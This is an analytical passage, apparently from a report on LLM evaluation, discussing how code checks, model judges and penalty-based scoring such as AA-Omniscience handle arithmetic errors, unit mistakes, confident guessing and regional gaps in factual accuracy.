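In answer B, the minutes add up to 80, and the model carries the hour but drops the remaining 20 minutes. The later steps follow correctly from that mistake, giving a fluent but wrong answer of 4 h 50 min and 14:30. In answer C, the first sum is ten minutes too high and the second is ten minutes too low. Answer D is correct until the last sentence, which swaps two digits.

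Three kinds of grading would treat these answers as follows:

| Answer | Check of the stated time | Check of each sum | Overall quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | High |
| B | Fail | One sum fails | Probably high |
| C | Pass | Two sums fail | Probably high |
| D | Fail | Pass | Probably high |

Checking the stated time gives A and C the same result, and checking the sums gives A and D the same result, but the two checks together distinguish all four answers. The quality score helps least, because all four answers are equally clear and polite. A judge that redoes the sums should catch B, but GPT-4-Turbo, grading answers alone, missed 44% of planted errors like the one in D.

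Answer D would mislead the traveller even though its arithmetic is correct. Answer C gives the right arrival time, but its first sum implies that the second train leaves at 13:10 instead of 13:00. A model that gets to 14:50 by luck will probably get the next journey wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term "miracle steps" for solutions that take invalid steps and then suddenly reach the correct answer. The second sum in C would fit that description.

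### Checking the sums with code

Once a program has the right quantities, it can check such sums without error. The journey takes 165 + 35 + 110 = 310 minutes. Departure is 580 minutes after midnight, so arrival is at 890 minutes, or 14:50. The program gives the same result every time, and a wrong figure in the answer can't affect its calculation, whereas wrong answers did mislead GPT-4 when it graded mathematics questions in MT-Bench.

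The same program can test every sum written out in the answer, but it would not detect a missing one. If the answer leaves out the wait and correctly adds 2 h 45 min and 1 h 50 min to get 4 h 35 min, only the check of the result will fail.

Most of the difficulty lies in extracting quantities from free text. Suppose the accepted answer is "14:50". Exact match rejects "2:50 pm", but a program that also accepts any text containing "2:50" will pass "12:50". If the question asks for a duration and the answer is 5 h 10 min, a model might give "5.17 hours", which is correct to two decimals. A program could misread this as 5 h 17 min. Even if it converts the figure correctly, it gets 310.2 minutes instead of 310 and rejects the answer unless the check allows for rounding. The program could also make the opposite mistake and accept "5.10 hours", which is 5 h 6 min.

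Allowing for rounding also needs some care, because even a small percentage tolerance can accept a wrong time. If a grader converts the correct arrival time, 14:50, to 890 minutes after midnight, a 1% tolerance is almost nine minutes, so 14:42 would pass.

The program also needs a rule for which number counts as the answer. If it accepts any matching number in the text, it passes answer D because 14:50 appears in its working. If it takes the last number, it fails a correct answer that ends with "so you will be there before 15:00". Steps are even harder to extract, because a model may write "after the wait it is one o'clock" without an equation.

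*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tested how well programs and models convert dates and times written in unusual forms, such as "19:34, Tuesday 31#March#2026", to a standard format. The best of six software libraries converted 36% correctly. Few models would write a travel time that strangely, so ordinary answers should be easier to read, but the result shows how easily fixed rules fail on unusual formats.

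Small language models varied widely in accuracy on the same task. Qwen3 4B converted 70–76% of the dates correctly, depending on the prompt. Llama 3.2 3B converted 3.8% when asked directly and 54.1% when the prompt included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 scored between 89% and 98%. After fine-tuning on generated examples, small Qwen 2.5 models made no mistakes on new dates, either when converting them or when adding 250 days to them.

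### Clock times in a fixed format

A test can avoid much of the extraction problem by telling the model how to write its answer. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) does this for clock and calendar questions that go well beyond the journey example. For instance, when daylight saving time begins, one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. The model must give its answer in a set form, such as a date and time with the offset from universal time, and a program fixes small deviations from that form before comparing the answer with the correct one.

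The benchmark reports separately how many answers had a valid format and how many were exactly right. The results cover 500 questions that a language model wrote and people checked. The longer prompt restates the required format and the rules of clock time.

| Model | Short prompt: valid format / correct | Longer prompt: valid format / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29.4% / 10.2% | 64.2% / 13.2% |
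| Mistral-7B | 56.2% / 17.0% | 74.0% / 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.8% / 12.0% | 100% / 30.2% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 54.0% / 28.0% | 100% / 45.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 95.6% / 73.2% | 95.0% / 73.0% |

It was unclear how much of Gemma's 88% error rate with the short prompt came from bad formatting. With the longer prompt, every answer had a valid format and 70% were still wrong, so formatting didn't cause those errors. Better formatting doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On a larger set of computer-generated questions, the longer prompt raised Phi-4's share of valid answers from 74.6% to 97.8% but lowered its accuracy from 40.8% to 35.8%.

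Fine-tuning helped mainly with questions like those in the training data. Models of 7 to 14 billion parameters scored 74.6–86.6% on the computer-generated questions but only 36.6–45.2% on the 500 more natural ones. A team that tested only on generated questions would have greatly overestimated how well its model handles times.

### Judges that trip over units

A model judge with a reference answer avoids many of the problems with fixed rules, but it can make its own mistakes with units. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) checked 100 verdicts by each of three judges that had the correct answers. The judges were grading answers to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

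| Judge | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. In the journey example, accepting "310 hours" would be a false pass, and rejecting "310 minutes" because the reference reads "5 h 10 min" would be a false fail. Numbers seem to be harder for Gemma-2-27B, since its error rates on HotpotQA's factual questions were only 4% and 1%.

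If these figures are rates among wrong and correct answers, a model that answers 70 of 100 problems correctly would score 74.5% with Gemma-2-27B as the judge and 63% with GPT-4o. That 11.5-point difference is larger than the gain from Goldie and colleagues' training method, which raised a model's GSM8K score from 68.5% to 76.5%. They used one judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, for both scores, and found that the three judges ranked models in the same order. A team that changed judges between two measurements could easily mistake the difference between judges for progress.

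Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, tested the underlying skill directly by showing 49 open models pairs of sentences and asking whether the second followed from the first. One pair gives a sea urchin's size as 40 mm and then as 4 cm. Another gives a hoard's weight as 285 kilograms and then as 285 grams. On these unit questions, where guessing would be right half the time, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both right 78% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 83%. All three did better, at 89–93%, when the only difference was between digits and words, such as "16" and "sixteen".

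Special training in mathematics didn't reliably help. MetaMath-Mistral-7B got 63% on units, slightly less than an ordinary version of Mistral-7B. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores. Even so, small models that get a fifth of simple unit conversions wrong are poorly suited to judging travel times. A program with a conversion table can do the conversions instead.

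### EasyMath

*EasyMath* (Karki, Kamphuis and Frey, 2025) used code to grade 23 models with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. The test has 370 questions in 13 categories, from basic arithmetic and percentages to geometry and multi-step problems. One question is a word problem about how long it takes to drive 180 miles at 60 mph.

The grading program extracts every mathematical expression from the answer and converts it to a standard notation. It then compares the expressions with the correct result, first as text, then by numerical value, and finally by algebra, so that two different ways of writing the same formula count as equal. The answer passes if any comparison succeeds, but the program requires a stricter match in categories such as basic arithmetic and large numbers.

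| Model | Average | Word problems | Multi-step | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1.9% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 28.8% | 42% | 16% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 48.8% | 60% | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 88.3% | 92% | 88% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.9% | 82% | 76% | 20% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16.8% | 6% | 12% | 16% |
| AceMath-1.5B | 95.7% | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.9% | 94% | 76% | 28% |
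| Gemma-3-4B | 91.4% | 100% | 88% | 84% |

Accuracy rises with size within a model family, but training matters at least as much. Qwen2.5-0.5B beat Llama-3.2-3B, which is six times its size, and the older Pythia-1.4B did worse than SmolLM2-135M. Models that could solve nearly all the word problems still had difficulty with large numbers.

Adding the sentence "I will now reason step by step to solve this" modestly raised Pythia-1.4B's average score, from 16.8% to 22.9%. Its score on word problems rose from 6% to 28%, while its score on basic arithmetic fell from 60% to 50%, a difference of one question. But two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained to reason at length scored 87.9% and 90.0%, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 93.1%.

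Some of the gain from written reasoning could come from the grading, because a longer answer contains more numbers and the program accepts an answer if any of them matches. Karki and colleagues estimate that a wrong answer has a 4.2% chance of mentioning the correct result by accident, and that correcting for this would lower Llama-3.2-1B's score by about one point. They based the estimate on the numbers in each question and its usual solution, not on a count of actual answers. It also leaves out cases like answer D, where the model works out the right result and then states a different one.

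Scores for the smallest models vary from run to run. Over ten runs, SmolLM2-135M scored between 20.8% and 26.8%, while Gemma-3-4B stayed between 90.5% and 91.4%. One run of a very small model is not enough to detect an improvement of a few points.

Karki and colleagues also ran six models on GSM8K, and all six scored zero. They conclude that GSM8K is too hard for small models. But one of the six, AceMath-1.5B, solved 96% of EasyMath and 32% of the harder MATH collection. More likely, the GSM8K grading program failed to find the answers in the models' output.

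### ORCA

Larger models also did badly on a stricter test of everyday calculations. For *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues asked five chatbots 500 questions on subjects such as finance, health and physics in October 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The correct answers came from Omni Calculator, a calculator website where most of the research team worked.

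| Type of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Rounding or precision | 34.7% |
| Calculation | 33.4% |
| Wrong formula or method | 13.4% |
| Wrong assumption | 11.8% |
| Wrong input values | 4.7% |
| Other | 2.0% |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculator's displayed result after rounding. Gemini worked out a body mass index of 31.874 but gave it as 31.8 instead of 31.9. For a deposit that grows to $53,892.27, DeepSeek's answer was $1.82 too low. Both were precision errors. If all precision errors had passed, the average score of the five models would have risen from 54% to about 70%. Whether they should pass depends on the use, since a bank needs the cents but someone planning their savings doesn't.

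The calculator's answers also contain assumptions that the questions don't state. One question asks how much a person will have at 67 if they are 35 now, have $40,000, save $500 a month and earn 7% a year, compounded annually. Omni's answer is $1,009,919.76 and Grok's was $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to Grok's calculation of the growth of the original $40,000, but that error accounts for only $48. Grok's total is exactly what the calculation gives if each year's $6,000 earns interest from the start of the year, and Omni's is the total if it earns interest only from the end. The question mentions monthly payments, so neither assumption is obviously right.

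Another question asks for the adult weight of a 3 kg puppy aged six weeks. The expected answer comes from a rule of thumb that divides the weight by the age in weeks and multiplies by 52, and DeepSeek failed because it used a different rule. Checking the final number is reliable only if the question gives enough information to determine it.

The five models are now more than a year old. The leading models of late 2026 should make far fewer calculation errors, especially when they can run code, but better arithmetic won't help them identify which rule of thumb a calculator uses.

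### Right results from faulty steps

In *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025) tested whether models notice errors in the steps. They gave each model a problem with a worked solution and asked it to say whether the solution was correct, repair it if necessary and state the final answer. Some of the faulty solutions in their dataset, MWP-MISTAKE, were correct solutions that a program had altered by swapping or replacing numbers, changing operations, inserting an irrelevant step, or reordering or deleting steps. The others came from small models that had reached a wrong answer.

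These are results for GSM8K problems. Detection is an F1 score, and the other figure is the share of correct final answers:

| Model | Altered solutions: detection / final answer | Small models' solutions: detection / final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 / 98% | 0.86 / 84% |
| o1 | 0.70 / 96% | 0.84 / 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.80 / 85% | 0.70 / 40% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.59 / 90% | 0.26 / 44% |
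| Llama-2-7B | 0.07 / 72% | not tested |

Llama-2-7B detected almost none of the alterations but still gave the right final answer 72% of the time. Singh and colleagues suggest that models had memorised some of the problems from their training data.

Their published example points to a simpler explanation. Gerald has to earn $400 in eight months by doing chores at $10 each, so he needs $50 a month, or five chores. In one altered solution, he has eight months "because 12 * 4 = 8" and needs $50 "because 400 - 8 = 50". But the last line still has 50 / 10 = 5, and that sum appears in all six altered versions of this example. A model could copy the 5 without reading the rest. The small models' solutions ended in a wrong answer, so there was nothing correct to copy, and Qwen2-7B's share of right answers fell from 90% to 44%. (Those problems were probably harder too, since a small model had already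 failed them.)

Estimates of how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning differ widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 44–63% of the correct GSM8K answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counts reasoning as flawed if it scores below a quality cut-off, and suggests that longer working may give a model more chances to fall short. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looked more closely at 24 correct answers to technical questions, each with an error in its reasoning. Only two lacked a valid argument for the conclusion, and in some of the others the model had corrected its own mistake. A high rate of flawed steps may therefore include many harmless errors.

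Knowing the right result doesn't help a grader find such errors, because the result already matches. Even a full worked solution may not be enough. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first wrong step in a student's work even when given the reference solution. A program that recomputes each written sum would flag the first line of answer C, which gives 2 h 45 min plus 35 min as 3 h 30 min instead of 3 h 20 min.

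## Confident guesses on short factual questions

A short factual answer is only a name, a date or a number, without the steps that a grader can check in a written calculation. A model that can't recall the answer may guess or abstain, and a guess looks no different from a recalled answer. Most tests give zero for both a wrong guess and an abstention, but AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues introduced in November 2025, subtracts a point for each wrong guess.

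### Questions and formulas

The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and medicine to software. GPT-5 wrote them from academic and industry sources, then reworded or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. Models answer from memory, without a search tool. The prompt calls for only the answer and includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compares each answer with a reference.

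If c answers are correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and very different rates. Here are two invented models on 1,000 questions:

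| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 480 | 60 |
| Abstained | 120 | 540 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 10% |
| Net score | −8 | 34 |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 55% | 13% |

When model A answers a question, the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. Model B often gives no answer, but the answers it does give are usually correct.

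The grading instructions mistakenly tell the grader to accept a wrong number in one example. The reference gives a man's height as "1.73 m", and "1.75" is marked acceptable because the question already mentions metres, which only justifies leaving out the unit. Another rule in the same prompt requires numbers to match to the last significant figure, so a grader that follows it will reject this answer.

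### Results from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 of the test. The new version dropped the questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others. Models scored two points lower on it, on average, than on the original.

The next table gives results for three leading models on the new version, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort settings in brackets control how much a model reasons before it answers. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score and its rate, and the last column follows from the two before it.

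| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | about 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 48% | 4% | 2% |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. A model can have a 59% rate even when most of its answers are correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was about two thirds, for instance, it answered about 20% of all questions wrongly.

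Opus 5.5 and Argon have similar net scores, but Opus answers about 17 more questions per hundred correctly and about 15 more wrongly. Which model is better depends on how harmful errors are. If each wrong answer lost two points instead of one, Argon would lead by about 44 to 31.

A model's rate can also change with the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the original set. On version 1.1, the rates were 4% and 50%, respectively. A team that wants to know how often a model guesses on questions about the team's own subject should measure that directly.

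Still, the leading models have improved a lot since the test came out, when only three of 36 models had a net score above zero and the best scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, so it was wrong on about half of all questions.

### Small models

Jackson and colleagues found that among open-weight models, accuracy rose clearly with size, but larger models didn't consistently guess less. Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has nine billion parameters, had a better net score than other models of its size and some larger ones.

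In September 2026, two small models, MiniCPM5-1B (1%) and G9v3-3B (12%), had the lowest hallucination rates on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. A small model can therefore avoid nearly all wrong guesses, but a low rate is not evidence that it can answer the questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B gave at most about 60 wrong answers to the 6,000 questions, so its net score can't be much below −1 even if it got almost none right.

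Much larger models did worse on that measure. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported net scores of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B, −45 for Gemma 4 31B and −10 for GPT-5 at medium effort. A score of −42 means 42 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions, so Qwen3.5 27B was wrong on at least 42% and right on at most 29%. MiniCPM5-1B would rank above all three, which is a good reason to publish accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

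A model that knows little can have a low rate and still get most of its answers wrong, because the rate counts wrong answers only as a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper model from 2025, had an accuracy of 16% and a rate of 26%. Per hundred questions, that is 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, so about 58% of its answers were wrong. Opus 5.5 has a rate nearly twice as high, but only about 21% of its answers were wrong. A small model that knew 5% of the answers and guessed wrongly on a tenth of the other questions would get about two thirds of its answers wrong.

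Abstentions are most useful when the application can act on them. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit systems with a search tool, because a model that recognises what it doesn't know can look it up. But knowledge also helps with searching, since a model has to understand an acronym in the question to search for the right thing.

SimpleQA, an earlier test of the same kind, has 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes them as deliberately hard for the leading models of the time, and GPT-4o got fewer than half right. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut it to 1,000 checked and revised questions, which models must answer without tools. On questions this hard, differences between small models will mostly reflect how often they abstain. Comparing what they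 know also requires easier questions, such as what a country's capital is.

### Why facts run out before grammar

Small models learn grammar before facts because every sentence in the training text is an example of grammar, while many facts appear only a few times. Imitation models pick up style more easily than knowledge for much the same reason.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how much a model can store by training models on controlled sets of facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington). The limit was about two bits per parameter, even when each parameter was compressed to eight bits. At that rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

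By this measure, even a small model has plenty of room for common facts. Choosing one capital from 200 known names takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits, so the capitals of 200 countries need about 1,500 bits. At two bits per parameter, a model with one billion parameters can store two billion bits. Alpaca had seven billion parameters, so lack of space doesn't explain its error about Tanzania.

The figure of two bits holds when a model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it falls to one bit, according to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). Ordinary text repeats facts very unevenly. If mentions of facts follow Zipf's law, a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so when the most common fact appears a million times, the 10,000th appears 100 times and the millionth appears once. The model will have seen the usual wording of a sentence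 about a capital far more often than most of the facts that could complete it.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the number of facts a model can store grows in proportion to its size, and that rare facts are hard to learn in pre-training. It estimated that storing everything in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is far more than the other paper's figure of seven billion parameters for all of Wikipedia. The difference in how often the models saw each fact accounts for only a factor of two, so most of the gap must come from how the two papers define and count what a model has to store. Neither figure reliably indicates how many facts a particular small model knows.

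Tests of finished models support the general pattern, though. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall rises with both model size and the frequency of the topic. The link with size is close enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses factual questions to estimate models' undisclosed parameter counts. Reasoning depends less on size. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 on Artificial Analysis' overall index in April but trailed it by more than 30 points on AA-Omniscience.

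### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Limited knowledge explains why a model can't answer a question, but not why it guesses anyway. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for an accepted answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". However unsure the model is about which answer the grader will accept, at least one possible answer has some chance of being accepted. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best strategy.

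Grading that gives no credit for expressing uncertainty is very common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that use it, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Developers who choose the version of a model that scores best on such tests will tend to choose one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards guessing.

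A penalty changes the calculation. Let a correct answer earn one point, a wrong one cost k points and an abstention earn nothing. If the model's answer has a probability P of being right, answering pays when

P − k × (1 − P) > 0, which means P > k / (1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

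A small model might know the answers to 10 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its expected score from 10 to 19 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but lowers it to 10 + 9 − 81 = −62 if each wrong answer loses a point.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't do this. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% sure is following the prompt sensibly, but on average it misses out on points by declining questions where its confidence is between 50% and 80%.

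The firm's overall index adds a further complication. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy now counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With an accuracy of C and a rate of H, both written as fractions, one more guess raises the total only if its chance of being right is above

1 / (3 − 2C − H).

The threshold is 40% for a model with an accuracy of 20% and a rate of 10%, 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and over 80% for Claude Opus 5.5. It is higher for stronger models because they get fewer questions wrong or leave fewer unanswered, so each extra error raises their rate more. A single instruction therefore could not give all models the right threshold.

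### Objections to penalties

A weakness of this scoring is that a model can do well by refusing to answer. At launch, a model that abstained on all 6,000 questions would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth of 36. On the newer index, it would get 5 of the 15 points for AA-Omniscience. Jackson and colleagues point out that no model did this; even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. A model that answers everything with 50% accuracy would then score 25 instead of zero.

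The same problem is more serious in training. *KARL* (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The models often learned to abstain on everything. Early in training, most attempts at a hard question fail. A model that is right 20% of the time averages a reward of −0.6 for answering, so it does better by abstaining. Once it stops answering, it gets no reward for the questions it could have learned to answer. Rewarding only correct answers avoided this collapse and improved accuracy, but the models then almost never abstained.

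*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. The method worked particularly well for larger models, so it may be least effective for small models, where it is most needed.

Penalties also depend on a model's confidence roughly matching its chance of being right. If a model is 95% confident that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, even a nine-point penalty won't make it abstain. Penalties can discourage low-confidence guesses, but they do little about common misconceptions.

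Finally, some users would rather have an uncertain answer than none. A model asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns might reply that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. It was Ginet, so the reply would help someone willing to check two names. AA-Omniscience counts it as not attempted, the same as a bare "I don't know". This scoring is probably right for a test of what models know, but it gives developers no reason to prefer the more helpful reply.

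### Differences between countries

Accuracy also depends on which country a question is about. WorldBench, a test from 2024, asks models for World Bank statistics on individual countries. *BRoverbs* (2025) reports that WorldBench found notably higher error rates for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa. WorldBench takes its data for all countries from the same source, so differences in question difficulty are less likely to explain the gap than they would be in a test built from news articles.

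*TiEBe* (2025) found a similar pattern for events. It has over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions over ten years, based on Wikipedia's yearly summaries. For events before every model's training cutoff, accuracy correlated with a region's GDP, human development and years of schooling. The language of the question mattered less, except that models did much worse in languages with little written material online, such as Tok Pisin and Amharic.

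Wealth may not be the whole explanation. In *ListQA* (2026), where the correct answer is a list of facts, models did best on South America, North America and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia. This gap appeared in every model family and at every model size. The likely cause is that the training text contains less about Africa and Asia.

An average over all questions can hide such differences. North America accounts for 78% of the questions in *ListQA*, so a drop of 20 points on every other continent would lower the overall score by only 4.4 points. AA-Omniscience has a similar limitation, since all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

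Even a test with one question per country needs separate results for each region. A model that names 176 of 195 capitals correctly has an accuracy of 90%. If all 19 errors are on Africa's 54 countries, its accuracy there is only 65%.

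## Small language models scored by a panel of judges

Many uses of small models, such as summarising or explaining, have no answer key, unlike tests of short facts. Evaluators often use models as judges to score these answers, and sometimes average the scores of several judges so that the result doesn't depend on one. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models of 1 to 12 billion parameters in this way.

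### Twelve small models in Arabic

The benchmark has 240 Arabic tasks, 30 in each of eight domains such as history, religion and mathematics. Each task tests one of ten skills, such as summarising a text or drawing a logical conclusion. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat each gave every answer one score from 0 to 5, and the final score was the mean of the three. The scoring guide covers correctness, clarity, completeness and fit to the skill being tested. It tells the judges to reward correctness first and to be strict with factual errors, but it includes no reference answers.

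The last column of the table gives the share of answers for which the judges' highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. For the bottom three models, the overall score is the plain average of their ten skill scores.

| Model | Size | Overall | Questions on a given text | Logical reasoning | Judges far apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12B | 4.55 | 4.72 | 4.49 | 14% |
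| Aya | 8B | 4.37 | 4.57 | 3.82 | 19% |
| C4AI Command Arabic | 7B | 4.36 | 4.43 | 3.86 | 16% |
| Fanar | 9B | 4.30 | 4.65 | 3.73 | 22% |
| Tiny Aya Global | 3.35B | 4.23 | 4.44 | 3.48 | 23% |
| ALLaM | 7B | 4.19 | 4.43 | 3.42 | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 4.17 | 4.43 | 4.05 | 22% |
| Thinking Camel | 7B | 3.82 | 3.96 | 2.98 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B | 3.32 | 3.40 | 3.02 | 17% |
| Yi 1.5 | 9B | about 2.2 | 2.81 | 2.06 | 15% |
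| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to Llama | 8B | about 2.2 | 2.61 | 2.22 | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to Qwen | 8B | about 2.1 | 2.43 | 2.61 | 27% |

Size alone doesn't explain the ranking. Tiny Aya Global beat six models at least twice its size, and Yi, with nine billion parameters, scored well below the smallest Gemma. Alsubhi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how well each model's training covered Arabic and instruction following. They publish no margins of error, so small differences, such as the 0.007-point gap between Aya and C4AI, mean little.

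The study has no human scores to compare with the judges' scores. People reviewed only the 561 answers, about a fifth of the total, on which the judges' scores differed greatly. Claude Haiku was the harshest judge of 453 of these, and its scores for all 561 averaged 2.6, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 3.7 for DeepSeek-Chat. In mathematics and logic, the reviewers found that judges sometimes rewarded wrong answers or marked down correct ones, and that some scores contradicted the judge's own explanation. The review did not change any scores, and it could not catch wrong answers that all three judges scored highly, because it covered only answers on which they disagreed widely.

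### What one blended score can hide

Suppose one of the tasks asks for the capital of Tanzania, and a model replies in clear, complete Arabic that it is Dar es Salaam. If one judge recognises the error and gives 1 point while the other two give 5, the average is 3.7. The scoring guide gives 3 points for a partially correct answer, so the wrong answer scores higher than a partially correct one should. If all three judges miss the error, the answer gets full marks.

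Averaging scores over tasks also hides factual errors. A model that earns 5 points on 80% of its answers and 1 point on the 20% that are false has an average of 4.2. A model that is always correct but a little clumsy, earning 4 points on 80% of its answers and 5 on the rest, has the same average. The two models are very different for someone who needs reliable facts. A separate rating for accuracy, as Wu and Aji proposed, would distinguish them as long as the judges noticed the errors.

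### How false passes change a comparison

The effect is easiest to calculate when a judge simply passes or fails each answer. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are correct, s the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The observed pass rate is

observed = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Take a judge with s = 0.95 and f = 0.30 and two models that are right 40% and 80% of the time. Per hundred answers:

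| True accuracy | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 18 | 56% |
| 80% | 76 | 6 | 82% |

The weaker model gains 16 points and the stronger one only 2, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 26. With this judge, a model's score is too high whenever its true accuracy is below 86%. Above that level, the score is too low because the judge fails more correct answers than it passes wrong ones.

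If s and f are the same for both models, and s is larger than f, the better model still comes out ahead. The order can reverse when f differs. Here is a model with a plain style and one whose polished style makes its errors harder to spot, both with s = 0.95:

| Model | True accuracy | f | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 0.10 | 57 + 4 = 61% |
| Polished | 50% | 0.40 | 47.5 + 20 = 67.5% |

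The polished model overtakes the plain one as soon as the judge passes more than 27% of its wrong answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal between two real small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, so their true accuracy was known. Fiedler removed the chosen letter from each answer and asked a judge whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. These results use Mistral Large as the judge. The pass rates come from a separate third of the questions, so they don't reproduce the judged accuracy exactly.

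| Subject and model | True accuracy | Judged accuracy | s | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Gemma | 76.6% | 69.9% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Biology, Qwen | 71.8% | 82.6% | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Law, Gemma | 33.4% | 72.3% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Law, Qwen | 30.8% | 69.8% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, Gemma | 73.8% | 77.6% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, Qwen | 73.5% | 82.2% | 0.95 | 0.43 |

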